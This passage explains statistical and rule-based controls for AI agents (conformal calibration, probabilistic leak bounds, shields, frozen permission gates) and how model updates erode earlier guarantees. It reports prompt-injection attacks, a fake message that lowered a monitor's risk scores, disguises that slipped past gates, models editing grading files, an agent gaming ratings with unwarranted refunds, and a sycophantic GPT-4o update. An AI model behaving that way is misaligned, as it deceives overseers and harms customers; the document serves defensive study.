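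Agreement among ten sampled answers was the best score on seven of the eight datasets. On those seven, it ranked a bad answer as riskier than a good one roughly 60% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores based on the model's own token probabilities often did little better than guessing. These models are small by late-2026 standards, so their base risks are a poor guide to those of current models, but the minimum is arithmetic and applies to any model. A shop can therefore estimate its agent's base risk and check whether a target is practical before calibrating.

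### When the average hides a group

A threshold that meets the target error rate across all cases can far exceed it on some kinds of cases. Suppose 400 of every 10,000 cases concern gift orders, where the buyer and the recipient may give conflicting accounts.

| Group | Cases | Wrongful refunds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift orders | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All other orders | 9,600 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

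The overall rate is within the limit, but the rate for gift orders is 20 times the limit. A fraudster who notices this will start buying gifts, which changes the mix of cases and breaks exchangeability.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give a medical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor's predicted ranges for a drug's effect could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

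*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found a milder version of this in predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. The standard method, which aims for correct coverage on average over all patients, covered too few outcomes in 44% of the high-risk subgroups. Calibrating separately for each subgroup within each split of the data did worse, covering too few in 71%. For one rare subgroup, the predicted range shrank to as little as a fifth of the usual width and missed the patients' outcomes. The paper's own method largely fixed the problem, but its ranges were typically 1.2 times as wide, and 2.1 times as wide for patients with more severe dementia.

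### Guarantees for individuals and for named groups

A customer might reasonably want the 0.5% to hold for cases exactly like their own. No useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about how cases are related. If cases differ in enough details, such as amounts, dates and wording, the calibration data will never include the customer's exact case. The data therefore can't rule out that refunds are always wrongful for that combination of details, even if they are nearly always right for similar ones.

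Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates turn this into a proof for prediction ranges, and the same argument works for the shop. For any given case, we can imagine a world that differs from the real one only in that the case occurs with a tiny probability and its refund is always wrongful. The guarantee has to hold in that world too, so the agent may issue the refund there with a probability of at most 0.5%. Calibration samples from the two worlds are almost always identical, so the same limit applies in the real world. Since this is true of every case, the agent would have to refer at least 99.5% of them. The shop can avoid this result by assuming that similar cases fail at similar rates, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

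A weaker requirement is that the limit hold in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases, however the group is defined. The shop can meet it by tightening the overall target to 0.05%. Even if all the violations fell in one such group, the group's rate would be at most 0.05%/0.1 = 0.5%. The tighter target needs at least 1,999 calibration cases instead of 199, and the agent will refer many more cases. For prediction ranges, Barber and colleagues proved that no method that must protect every possible group of that size does substantially better than this crude solution.

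Guarantees for a few groups named in advance are more practical. The shop calibrates a separate threshold for each group, using only that group's cases, and the average guarantee then holds within each group. Each group needs at least 199 labelled cases. If gift orders make up 4% of cases, a random sample would need about 5,000 cases to include 199 of them, so the shop should select extra gift orders for review.

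Setting a separate threshold for each group requires groups that do not overlap, but a gift order can also be a partial delivery. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives a method that allows overlapping groups. Guarantees about the thresholds the shop actually chose are still looser for small groups. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound for overlapping groups in which the slack is inversely proportional to the group's share of cases, so a group with 4% of cases has 25 times the slack of the whole population.

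A subgroup guarantee still holds only on average within the group, so the threshold for gift orders could work well for cheap gifts and badly for jewellery.

### Separate thresholds for the parts of a tool call

The same dilution can happen inside a single action. When an agent sends an email, text from an untrusted web page may legitimately influence the body but should never determine the recipient. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate phones, limiting the rate of harmful actions but treating each action as a whole. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) instead give each type of argument in a tool call its own threshold and limit.

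The method sorts arguments into roles, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command and content. A violation occurs when the system allows an argument that untrusted text has changed against the user's intent. The risk score measures how much more an argument resembles the untrusted text than it resembles the user's request. For each role, the method applies the conformal risk control rule to the calibration arguments with that role. At run time, an argument whose score is too high reverts to a trusted value if there is one. Otherwise, the agent abstains or asks a person.

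Targets make up about 12% of the arguments in the study, so a 1% limit on the average violation rate across all arguments could permit violations in about 8% of targets. In one test with a 10% limit, violations occurred in only 2.9% of all arguments, but every attacked target got through.

The experiments used recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Rahman and colleagues randomly split the recordings into calibration and test sets 20 times. With the limit set at 1% of targets, the separate thresholds let through violations in 0.0% to 0.3% of targets, depending on the model. Each single-threshold alternative either exceeded the limit for some model, with violation rates as high as 21.2%, or left one model able to complete only 0.4% of its tasks.

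Safety came at a considerable cost in completed tasks, as these averages over the six models show.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if flagged values are restored | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Conformal risk control on whole actions | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
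| Fixed threshold for each argument | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate calibrated threshold for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The whole-action method had a looser limit of 10%, which explains some of the difference. Also, nobody reran the agents after a block, so a live agent might have found another way to finish some of the tasks.

Rare roles had too few examples to meet the minimum sample size. Each model's calibration set contained 145 to 531 targets, enough for a 1% limit, but at most 22 credentials. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. They observed no credential violations, but the guarantee covers only the average over the pool, and credentials are again a small part of it. A 1% limit for credentials alone, at 95% confidence, would require about 300 credentials, and the sets for all six models together contained about 91.

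The protection this limit gives also depends on how common attacks are. In the recordings, 85% to 94% of the target arguments were under attack. If only one in 100 were, a system that let every attack through would still meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues address this by calibrating on attacked arguments alone, which limits the share of attacks that succeed if new attacks resemble those in the calibration set.

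A further test measured the effect of a poor score. The score works largely by spotting copied text, so the researchers removed the attacker's exact wording from the material. The score then did worse than chance at ranking attacked targets. After recalibration, violations stayed at or below 0.06%, but the system blocked or changed 84% of harmless arguments. When the attacker's text was present but disguised, a score that compared short runs of characters reduced that figure to 64%.

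## Combining permission rules with risk estimates

Many permission rules depend on facts that a program cannot look up. The shop's monitor can compare a refund with $200, but to enforce "send couriers no payment details", it has to recognise payment details in free text. Monitors often use a learned detector for this and apply a fixed rule to its output. In *MENTOR* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a specified procedure, a deterministic component makes the decision, but a language model supplies the facts that appear only in ordinary prose. If the detector makes a mistake, the decision can be wrong even when the rule is correct.

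### Two messages that each pass

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, Google DeepMind and collaborators, 2026) describes an agent that is about to send text to an outside service. The text draws on two earlier messages, and the policy forbids sending it if either message is sensitive. A detector gives the first message a 0.45 probability of being sensitive and the second 0.25. A monitor that treats any message below 0.5 as harmless allows the agent to send the text.

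The policy depends on the chance that at least one message is sensitive. If the messages' sensitivities are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.5875. If the messages are never both sensitive, it is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. If the second is sensitive only when the first is, it is 0.45. The detector's estimates of 0.45 and 0.25 are consistent with all three cases, so a monitor that must keep the risk of the whole action below 0.5 has to assume 0.70 and block the action.

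### The worst case over a chain of tool calls

Solko-Breslin and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole runs. They first use test cases and the Clopper–Pearson limit to bound how often each tool fails. The chances that these limits are wrong add up, so each limit needs a higher confidence level than the shop wants for the whole calculation.

The next step is to track how data flows through the tool calls. A copy of a sensitive file is sensitive. A merged file is sensitive if either source was. A redacted file is sensitive if the original was and the redaction failed. In the paper's worked example, an agent redacts one file, merges the result with a second file, copies the merged file and emails the copy to an outside vendor. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1.

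The monitor then computes the highest probability of a leak consistent with these numbers. The first file can be both sensitive and badly redacted at most 10% of the time, because redaction fails no more often than that. In the worst case, the second file is sensitive only on other occasions, which adds 20%, for a total of 30%. If the events are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272, or 27.2%. A shop that blocks every action with a leak probability of 30% or more would therefore block the email if it used the worst-case figure, but allow it if it assumed independence.

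Assuming independence can cause much larger errors than this. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice on one file, multiplying the two 10% failure rates gives 1%. But a tool that missed a card number the first time will probably miss it again, so the true rate may still be 10%.

The exact worst case can be found with a linear program. Its unknowns are the probabilities of every combination of true and false facts, and the tested rates and data-flow rules set linear constraints on them. The program maximises the total probability of the combinations in which the emailed file is sensitive. Each extra fact doubles the number of combinations. The six facts in the example give 64 combinations, but 40 facts would give more than a trillion.

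Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, or 820 numbers for 40 facts. Pairs are enough to express the data-flow rules, because a rule with more inputs can be split into steps with two inputs each. The numbers must also pass a consistency test, which rules out a negative variance for any weighted sum of the facts. For instance, three facts cannot each be true half the time if no two are ever true together, because the number of true facts would average 1.5 and have a variance of −0.75.

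Every genuine set of probabilities passes this test, but so do some impossible ones, so the relaxed maximum can be higher than the exact one but never lower. The monitor therefore blocks everything it would block using the exact maximum, and possibly more.

### How well the relaxation works

The tests covered 197 recorded shell tasks and 377 agent runs, leaving out those too large for the exact calculation. With the limit at 0.5, the relaxation blocked the same actions as the exact calculation. A simulation that assumed independence blocked only 70% of those actions in the shell tasks and 92% in the agent runs. Converting each detector's output to a yes or no first did about as badly, blocking 70% and 95%. The relaxation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, but almost two seconds on a third set of larger problems.

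A "violation" in this test is an action whose exact worst-case probability exceeds the limit. The team generated the detector probabilities at random and added its own data-sharing step to the shell tasks. The results therefore show that the relaxation computes the bound accurately and quickly, but they give little evidence of how many real leaks it would stop.

The method can also use known relationships between facts. In one variant, sensitive files tended to occur together, which lowers the chance that at least one file is sensitive. With a limit of 0.2, 61% of the independent simulation's blocks were justified, compared with 98% of the relaxation's.

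Without such knowledge, the bound grows quickly over a long run. If each of twenty messages has a 5% chance of being sensitive, the upper bound on the chance that at least one is sensitive reaches 100%, although the chance would be 64% if the messages were independent. An agent working on a long case would eventually be unable to send any messages. The method also needs a data-flow rule for each tool, and nobody can write one in advance for a script that the agent writes during the run.

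### When an attacker chooses the input

The bound holds for any correlation between errors, but only if the error rates are right. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker may know these rates but cannot influence them. They suggest this could be justified if the detector reads only trusted input or resists manipulation, but leave it to others to establish whether either is true.

Customers at the shop write much of the detectors' input. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction that gets the agent to spell out card numbers in words, a format the redaction tool always misses. The tool then fails on all of the attacker's files, although its failure rate on ordinary files is still only 10%. In the file example, the worst case rises from 30% to 100%, but the monitor still computes 30%.

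Learned monitors can be easy to mislead. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a research deployment in which a language model scored each tool call for risk, and a person reviewed every call that scored 3 out of 10 or higher. One fake user message lowered the average score of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the action scored too low for review.

A verifier can use a detector's tested failure rate for input that attackers cannot influence, and set the failure probability to 1 for all other input, because an attacker might fool the detector. If this blocks too much work, the shop needs a rule that does not rely on the detector, such as denying the agent access to card numbers.

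### What a deny list and a statistical gate leave open

Another way to combine the two kinds of control is to put a deny list after a learned gate. The gate approves a request only if the request's score passes a calibrated threshold, and the deny list then blocks any request listed on it. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati prove that each control keeps its own guarantee in this arrangement, but neither strengthens the other's guarantee.

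Suppose 10,000 requests should be refused. The deny list covers 9,900 of them, and the other 100 are of a type nobody anticipated. A gate that limits wrongful approvals to 1% of these requests can approve 100 of the 10,000. If those are the 100 missing from the list, every request of the unanticipated type gets through even though both controls work as specified.

The audit shows a milder version of this on an access policy that the researchers wrote themselves. The deny list missed about 4% of the unsafe requests. A gate with a 5% limit approved 4.7% of all unsafe requests but 39% of the unlisted ones, and adding the deny list did not change the rate for unlisted requests. Tightening the limit to 0.5% reduced that rate to 5.9%, but the gate then refused 20% of legitimate requests instead of 4%. On two policies based on real organisations, a gate with a 1% limit refused 70% and 22% of legitimate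 requests.

The shop can narrow the gap by calibrating separately on unsafe requests that are not on the deny list, as it can with gift orders. This calibration could still miss an even rarer type among them.

The deny list also depends on accurate information about each request. When the researchers removed some of that information, the list missed 60% of the requests it should have refused. A learned component that approved everything then let all of those through. This is another reason for the shop's monitor to fail closed.

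### Shields that look ahead

A monitor can also use probabilities to judge where an action may lead. This requires a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Before deployment, a program reduces the model to the features that matter for safety and computes the risk of each action in each state. At run time, the monitor, called a shield, blocks actions based on these risks rather than a deny list.

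For example, the model might show that paying before looking up the order leads to a wrongful refund in 5% of cases, even if the agent acts as carefully as possible afterwards, but in only 0.3% after a lookup. The shield applies a 0.5% limit on future risk as a yes-or-no rule for each action, so it blocks payment until the agent has looked up the order.

Some shields compare each action with the safest one available. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example in which the safest course still has a 10% chance of harm, and the shield allows any action that keeps that chance at or below 20%. Under such a shield, steps that are each acceptable can add up to a risk above the limit for the whole run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, construct a case where the safest course carries a 10% risk and a series of risky choices raises it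 to 27.1%.

They also prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit between 0 and 100% and never interfere with a compliant agent. Suppose half of all cases concern kettles and half toasters, paying without evidence always produces a wrongful refund, and the limit on wrongful refunds is 50%. An agent that skips the evidence for only one product is within the limit, but one that skips it for both has a rate of 100%. When an agent tries to skip the evidence in a kettle case, the shield has no way to determine what the agent would have done with a toaster. If the shield allows the shortcut for both products, an agent that always takes it will exceed the limit. If the shield blocks the shortcut for either product, it interferes with a compliant agent that skips the evidence only for that product.

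An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the cases the shield doesn't observe, so it can let the risk exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible, which keeps the risk within the limit, but in the experiments by Heck and colleagues, it allowed only the actions that a shield with no tolerance for added risk would allow.

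The shop can do better by dividing the allowance in advance, for example by permitting the shortcut for kettles only. Heck and colleagues build shields of this kind from logged runs. They add a permission only if even the worst agent the shield would then allow still meets the limit. These guarantees depend on the model's probabilities being correct, which is harder to ensure for customers than for a simulated robot.

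### A shield for a household agent

Few language-model agents have shields of this kind so far. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing agents' limits, includes only one study that deals with probabilistic safety. That study, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), tested a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small older model.

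One example rule is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on. It uses 30 recorded runs per task to estimate how often the agent moves from one combination of facts to another. During a new run, the monitor uses these estimates to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

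| Response when the probability of staying safe is below 90% | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it replan | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent made it much safer, mostly by preventing it from acting. The warning preserved most of the useful work but enforced nothing, because an agent can ignore a warning.

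These figures are measurements, not guaranteed limits. According to the analysis by Wang and colleagues, estimating the probability to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs, far more than 30. The method also assumes that the future depends only on the recorded facts. At the shop, the monitor could not distinguish an agent that has believed a false story from one that has heard a true story, unless the recorded facts differ between them.

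*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) reports that a shield that treated its estimates as exact certified a risk of zero, forbade nothing and failed. The paper's own shield allows for estimation error, and when it blocks a call, it has the model choose again. With it, a model with 3 billion parameters succeeded in 38.7% of runs instead of 3.3%. The model tended to raise its permissions before getting the required confirmation, and after a block it went back to get it.

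### Where uncertain judgement belongs

Zabolotnii proposes that learned judgements should not authorise actions. A detector's output may serve as evidence, but every mandatory check must pass separately, and an unknown result counts as a failure. Zabolotnii argues that if a learned component can authorise an action, nothing will block the action when that component is wrong.

This argument is mainly against weighted risk scores, in which low risk on one measure can offset high risk on another. In one vendor's introductory example, the system quarantines a message if the weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message with an 85% chance of being a request for credentials scores only 0.38 from that probability alone, so it passes. With the vendor's weights and threshold, Zabolotnii's test system let through 56 of 63 constructed coding actions that it should have blocked. Lowering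 the threshold to the smallest weight or below made the score agree with the separate checks in every case, because any one warning was then enough to block an action.

Separate checks still depend on detectors. Of 62 attacks the detectors were meant to catch, 16 got past both the separate checks and the retuned score because no detector recognised them. Separate checks with a threshold of 0.5 would also pass the two messages with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25.

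Solko-Breslin and colleagues would carry the probabilities through to the decision, because a yes-or-no conversion treats a message at 0.45 like one at 0.01, and that difference matters once an action depends on several messages. Their calculation also avoids the fault in the weighted score, since adding a harmless message never lowers the worst case. However, the shop must accept some chance of a leak and trust the tested error rates.

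Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an agent's authority should expand or shrink with the evidence supporting it. Evidence can stop applying to an agent's current work even if it is still accurate. For example, the shop's test on cases from July to September is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a rush of Christmas gift orders in December. The shop might then lower the limit for unattended refunds from $200 to $50 and restore it after a test on gift orders. New evidence could never raise the limit above a ceiling set by the shop's managers.

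When an agent's authority changes, earlier approvals may no longer be valid. If the agent gets approval for a $150 refund and the limit drops to $50 while the payment waits in a queue, the payment system must not rely on the earlier approval. Shajari's method gives each state of the agent's authority a version number and rejects any action approved under an old version. The prototype did this correctly in a simulated trading system, the only setting tested. The method also requires somebody to notice that conditions have changed, and incorrect evidence can widen the agent's authority as easily as correct evidence.

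These approaches suit different facts, so the shop can use all of them:

- If a record settles the fact, as with the refund amount, a fixed rule should decide.
- If an attacker can shape what the detector reads, or if a single violation is unacceptable, the detector may block actions but should never permit one that the fixed rules would refuse.
- If the shop can tolerate a stated rate of errors and has tested its detectors on input that nobody manipulates, it should carry the probabilities through and limit the total. Scanning reports that its own staff write for couriers is a suitable case.
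- If a limit rests on evidence from particular conditions, the limit should tighten when those conditions no longer hold, as with unattended refunds at Christmas.

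## What continued learning does to an earlier verdict

The shop tested a frozen agent, but in service the agent keeps saving notes, so it changes from day to day. Suppose a test in October supported the claim that at most 0.5% of cases end in a wrongful refund. By December the agent has saved 4,000 new notes, and the shop wants to know whether it can still quote that figure.

### Why a measured rate expires

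The case against quoting it has four premises.

1. Every run in the sample came from the October version.
2. The formula that turns a sample into a limit applies only to the system that produced the sample, on the kind of cases sampled.
3. The new notes change what the agent does in some cases.
4. The agent's own actions affect which customers write in and what feedback they leave, so the cases can change too.

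The first two premises imply that the October limit covers the October version on October's mix of cases. The other two imply that both the version and the mix may have changed since then. The December agent may well be better than the October one, but inferring that from the old sample requires a further premise about how much the two versions differ.

Suppose the shop knew that the two versions handle at most a share *d* of cases differently. Any case in which the December agent makes a wrongful refund is then either one where the October agent would do the same or one the two handle differently. If the mix of cases is unchanged, the December agent's rate of wrongful refunds is therefore at most the October agent's rate plus *d*. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for controllers that change between episodes. A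 threshold calibrated on one version of the controller is not directly valid for the next, so the method adds an offset that bounds the difference between them.

The length of an edit is a poor guide to *d*. Adding "give customers the benefit of the doubt" to the agent's instructions changes one line but could affect every case. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that small code edits do not make the whole updating process stable.

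Increases in risk add up over repeated updates even when they are known. Wei and colleagues show that if each update may raise the risk on old tasks by up to a fixed amount, the total possible rise is the sum of those amounts. At 0.05 percentage points per update, ten updates raise a limit of 0.5% to 1%. If 4,000 notes shared that 0.5-point rise equally, each could add only 0.000125 points, and confirming that for one note would take about 2.4 million clean comparisons.

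### When the agent's actions shape its data

The fourth premise is easy to overlook because ordinary software doesn't learn from its customers' reactions. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated service agent for 100 rounds, testing it with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn ratings.

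A tester who stopped at round 50 would have reported a stable agent, and the results up to then showed no downward trend. By contrast, retraining a model's weights on its own generated data produced a gradual decline over 200 training steps. The exact round means little with one model and ten queries, but the result shows that a single case can be enough to change an agent's behaviour.

The shop's ratings are also biased in favor of undeserved refunds. A customer who receives one has good reason to leave five stars, while the shop may not discover the mistake for 60 days. If the notes record only the rating, the agent learns from it before anyone knows the refund was a mistake.

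OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar bias in ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. An update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, the company's standard tests looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout. The user trial was weak evidence against this fault because it measured the same approval that the training had rewarded.

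### When old evidence still counts

Some evidence remains valid after an update because it never depended on the learned part. The proof that refunds on one order stay within $200 relies only on the monitor's rule and its record of earlier refunds. It also holds for the December agent, as long as the monitor, its records and its control of every payment route are unchanged.

When learning changes a model's weights, a proof can sometimes cover a whole range of future versions. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute a region around the current weights and certify that every setting inside it meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If later training would take the weights outside the region, the trainer moves them back inside. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new training data or the training method.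 When the model must keep several earlier abilities, its weights have to stay where the regions for those abilities overlap.

If the requirement concerns a distribution of inputs, the region is based on a sample from it, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It also doesn't guarantee performance on the new task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image recognition, hate-speech detection and adaptation to new languages. *SafeAdapt* (2026) certifies a similar region for systems trained by reinforcement learning. Within that region, the system chooses safe actions in a given set of situations. Neither kind of region covers a rewritten prompt or a new note, because those don't change the weights.

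Old data can also be reweighted to fit the new version. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) does this when the probability of each action under each version is known. Suppose the October agent has a 10% chance of refunding immediately, without asking for evidence, and the December agent has a 30% chance. The October test covered 1,000 cases and found two wrongful refunds, both immediate. The December agent is three times as likely to refund immediately, so each wrongful refund counts as three, and the estimated rate of wrongful refunds rises from 0.2% to 0.6%.

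The method then limits how far the new version may depart from the old one. It caps the ratio between the two versions' probabilities and starts with a cap so strict that the agent behaves like the October version. It loosens the cap as long as the weighted violations, plus one for the unknown next case, stay within the target. In this example, the December agent may refund at once in about 16.7% of cases. Each immediate refund then has a weight of 1.67, and the calculation gives

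(3 × 1.67)/1,001.67 ≈ 0.5%.

The harness enforces the cap by randomly rejecting some of the new version's proposals.

The resulting guarantee is an average over calibration samples, and it has some slack. If α is the target, *B* the largest possible loss, and ε the average relative change in the cap when one case is replaced by another, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, *B* − α) × ε.

For the shop, α is 0.5% and *B* is 1. If replacing one case moves the cap by 1% on average, the guaranteed limit is about 1.5%, three times the target. The method therefore suits tolerances of 10% or 20% better than very small ones. In one experiment on designing sequences with a small language model, without the cap, more than 80% of proposals soon broke the constraints. The method kept that share near the chosen level.

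Prinster and colleagues also assume that the old version met the target and that the mix of cases stays the same. The second assumption fails if word spreads that the shop refunds without asking for evidence. A shop that rents its model may be unable to obtain the probabilities.

### Freezing the boundary while the agent learns

A permission boundary doesn't need any of these corrections if learning cannot alter it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) build an agent around this idea in *Governed Individuation*. The operator writes a document that states the agent's task, its prohibitions and the most authority it may ever use. A program computes a digest of the document, a short code that changes if the document does. Anyone can recompute the digest when the agent starts and compare it with the published one. The digest doesn't cover the agent's weights, memory, skills or tools, so they can change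 without affecting it.

A gate outside the learned part checks every proposed action against the frozen document. It classifies each action by its effect, such as writing to a test file or reading a password, rather than by the name the agent gives the action. The agent may tighten its own limits freely, but loosening them requires the operator's cryptographic signature and produces a new digest.

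The main theorem bounds the probability that the agent exceeds its authority at any point in a run with *n* checks:

δ_A(*n*) + δ_impl + δ_hash.

The first term is the chance that the gate misjudges an effect during the run. The second is the chance that an action bypasses the gate, and the third is the chance that someone substitutes a different document with the same digest. The sum doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. A bad lesson can lead the agent to propose more forbidden actions, but each proposal still has to pass the same gate. The proof assumes that the learned parts can't write to the gate, the document or the store of signatures.

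Qin and colleagues tested the design on two small open models that repaired faulty code while receiving messages that the check was still failing. Without the gate, the models tried to edit the files used to grade them in 27% and 31% of runs. Each model did so in all 12 runs on one task. With the gate, no forbidden edit took effect, as the design guarantees if the gate recognises such edits.

The team therefore also attacked the gate, with eight ways of disguising each of four forbidden effects. A blocklist based on names let through 75% of the 32 attempts. A gate that worked out which file each path led to before the program ran let through 25%, and one that also checked which files the program opened let through none. The researchers chose the disguises rather than sampling attacks at random, so this last result can't be used to estimate the first term.

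With this design, instead of asking whether the agent has learned something dangerous, the operator asks whether a fixed program recognises effects correctly. This question is easier because the program stays the same, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that no program can answer it for every possible action. The shop is in a better position than most operators because its agent mainly makes payments, sends messages and saves notes.

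### New effects, and worse behaviour within the limits

An agent that writes its own tools can combine permitted steps into something forbidden. For example, it may be allowed to read a secret file and to send data over the network, but not to send the secret over the network. Qin and colleagues prove that an agent can add any number of new skills without gaining authority, provided the gate correctly recognises the effect of every basic step and every effect that arises when steps interact.

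Like any written rule, the proof covers only effects someone has described. If the refund agent writes a script that creates discount codes, the gate may classify a new code as a harmless database entry. A policy that blocks everything unlisted prevents this, but then a person has to approve each useful new tool. Wei and colleagues recommend that "creating capabilities must not confer authority", so a new tool should start with no permissions of its own.

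Without such a restriction, self-made tools are risky even when nobody attacks the agent. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool made for a harmless first task could be reused in a more sensitive second one. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, because either the tool was flawed or the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In a separate example, an agent built a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient.

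Behaviour can also get worse without any new effect. Xie and colleagues list ways memory misleads customer-service agents. One agent remembers full refunds for lost parcels and grants them for parcels the customer signed for. Another remembers that cheap gifts have no warranty and rejects every repair request for a gift. Both kinds of decision can pass a $200 cap. The frozen boundary still limits the shop's loss to $5,000 a day, but the agent may now reach that limit far more often.

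### Updates that are safe only separately

Even if the shop tests each update before accepting it, two updates that pass separately can cause a violation together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. An agent follows the rule that everyone in an authorised group may use the accounts on a list. At first, Bob is not in the group and no bank account is on the list. One update to the agent's prompt adds Bob to the group, and a separate update to its memory adds a bank account to the list. Each update is harmless alone, but together they let Bob use the bank account.

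To find such failures, the team ran the same request with the same model in four configurations:

| Configuration | First update | Second update | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Off | Off | Safe |
| 10 | On | Off | Safe, and the task still works |
| 01 | Off | On | Safe, and the task still works |
| 11 | On | On | This is the configuration under test |

The updates came from existing methods for improving an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, and the two updates in each pair changed different components. A pair was eligible only if it met the first three requirements, and it counted as a compositional failure if the fourth configuration broke a safety rule. The researchers also inspected the tool calls and their results for evidence that the violation arose only when both updates were active.

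| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

Testing every pair isn't enough either. The team tested sets of three updates that were safe individually and in pairs. With all three updates active, 15 of 138 sets failed on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 failed on Agent Security Bench. In all 18 cases, the original agent had also been safe.

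The experiments show that these failures occur without an attacker, since nobody designed the updates to cause harm. An attacker could presumably find more of them. The rates don't estimate how often updates clash in real products, as Zhang and colleagues say. All the experiments used one model, Qwen3-32B. The AgentDojo pairs came from 60 variants of a single banking task, combined with one memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool, so the 22 failures are closely related.

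In its early assessment of its sycophantic update, OpenAI similarly said that changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data had each looked beneficial individually but may have caused the sycophancy in combination.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. If memory, prompts and tools each have *n* possible entries, the number of ways to combine entries from two or three of these components is

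3*n*² + *n*³.

With ten entries in each component, there are 1,300 combinations. With 100 in each, there are 1,030,000, and one new note adds 10,200 more. This count takes at most one entry from each component, so it leaves out clashes between two notes. Testing can also miss a combination if no test case uses its parts together.

Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of entries that might interact. When an update arrives, their program looks for possible interactions near the changed entry, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. At run time, the monitor checks safety only when every entry in a mapped combination is active for the same action.

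| | AgentDojo | Agent-SafetyBench | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures without monitoring | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| Failures when every action is checked | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures with the mapped monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of actions the mapped monitor checks | 33.6% | 20.1% | 24.6% |

The mapped monitor added 20 to 33 seconds per task, while checking every action added 81 to 140 seconds. The monitor can miss a combination if the language model wrongly discards it. Its safety check also used each benchmark's own criterion for a violation, and the shop has no equally reliable test for a wrongful refund.

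A frozen boundary would prevent the failure in Bob's case if it contained the names of the people and accounts. It wouldn't help if it contained only the rule and looked up the names in the agent's prompt and memory, because learning could then widen the permissions without changing the rule. The shop's monitor has the same weakness if it accepts the agent's own notes as proof that an order is verified.

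### Audits followed by updates

An outside auditor has less control than the shop. A full audit can take months, and the owner may replace the model before it ends or soon after. One earlier proposal required the new model to give the same answers as the old one on the audited cases. If the audit covers enough cases to be reliable, this requirement leaves the owner almost no room to change the model.

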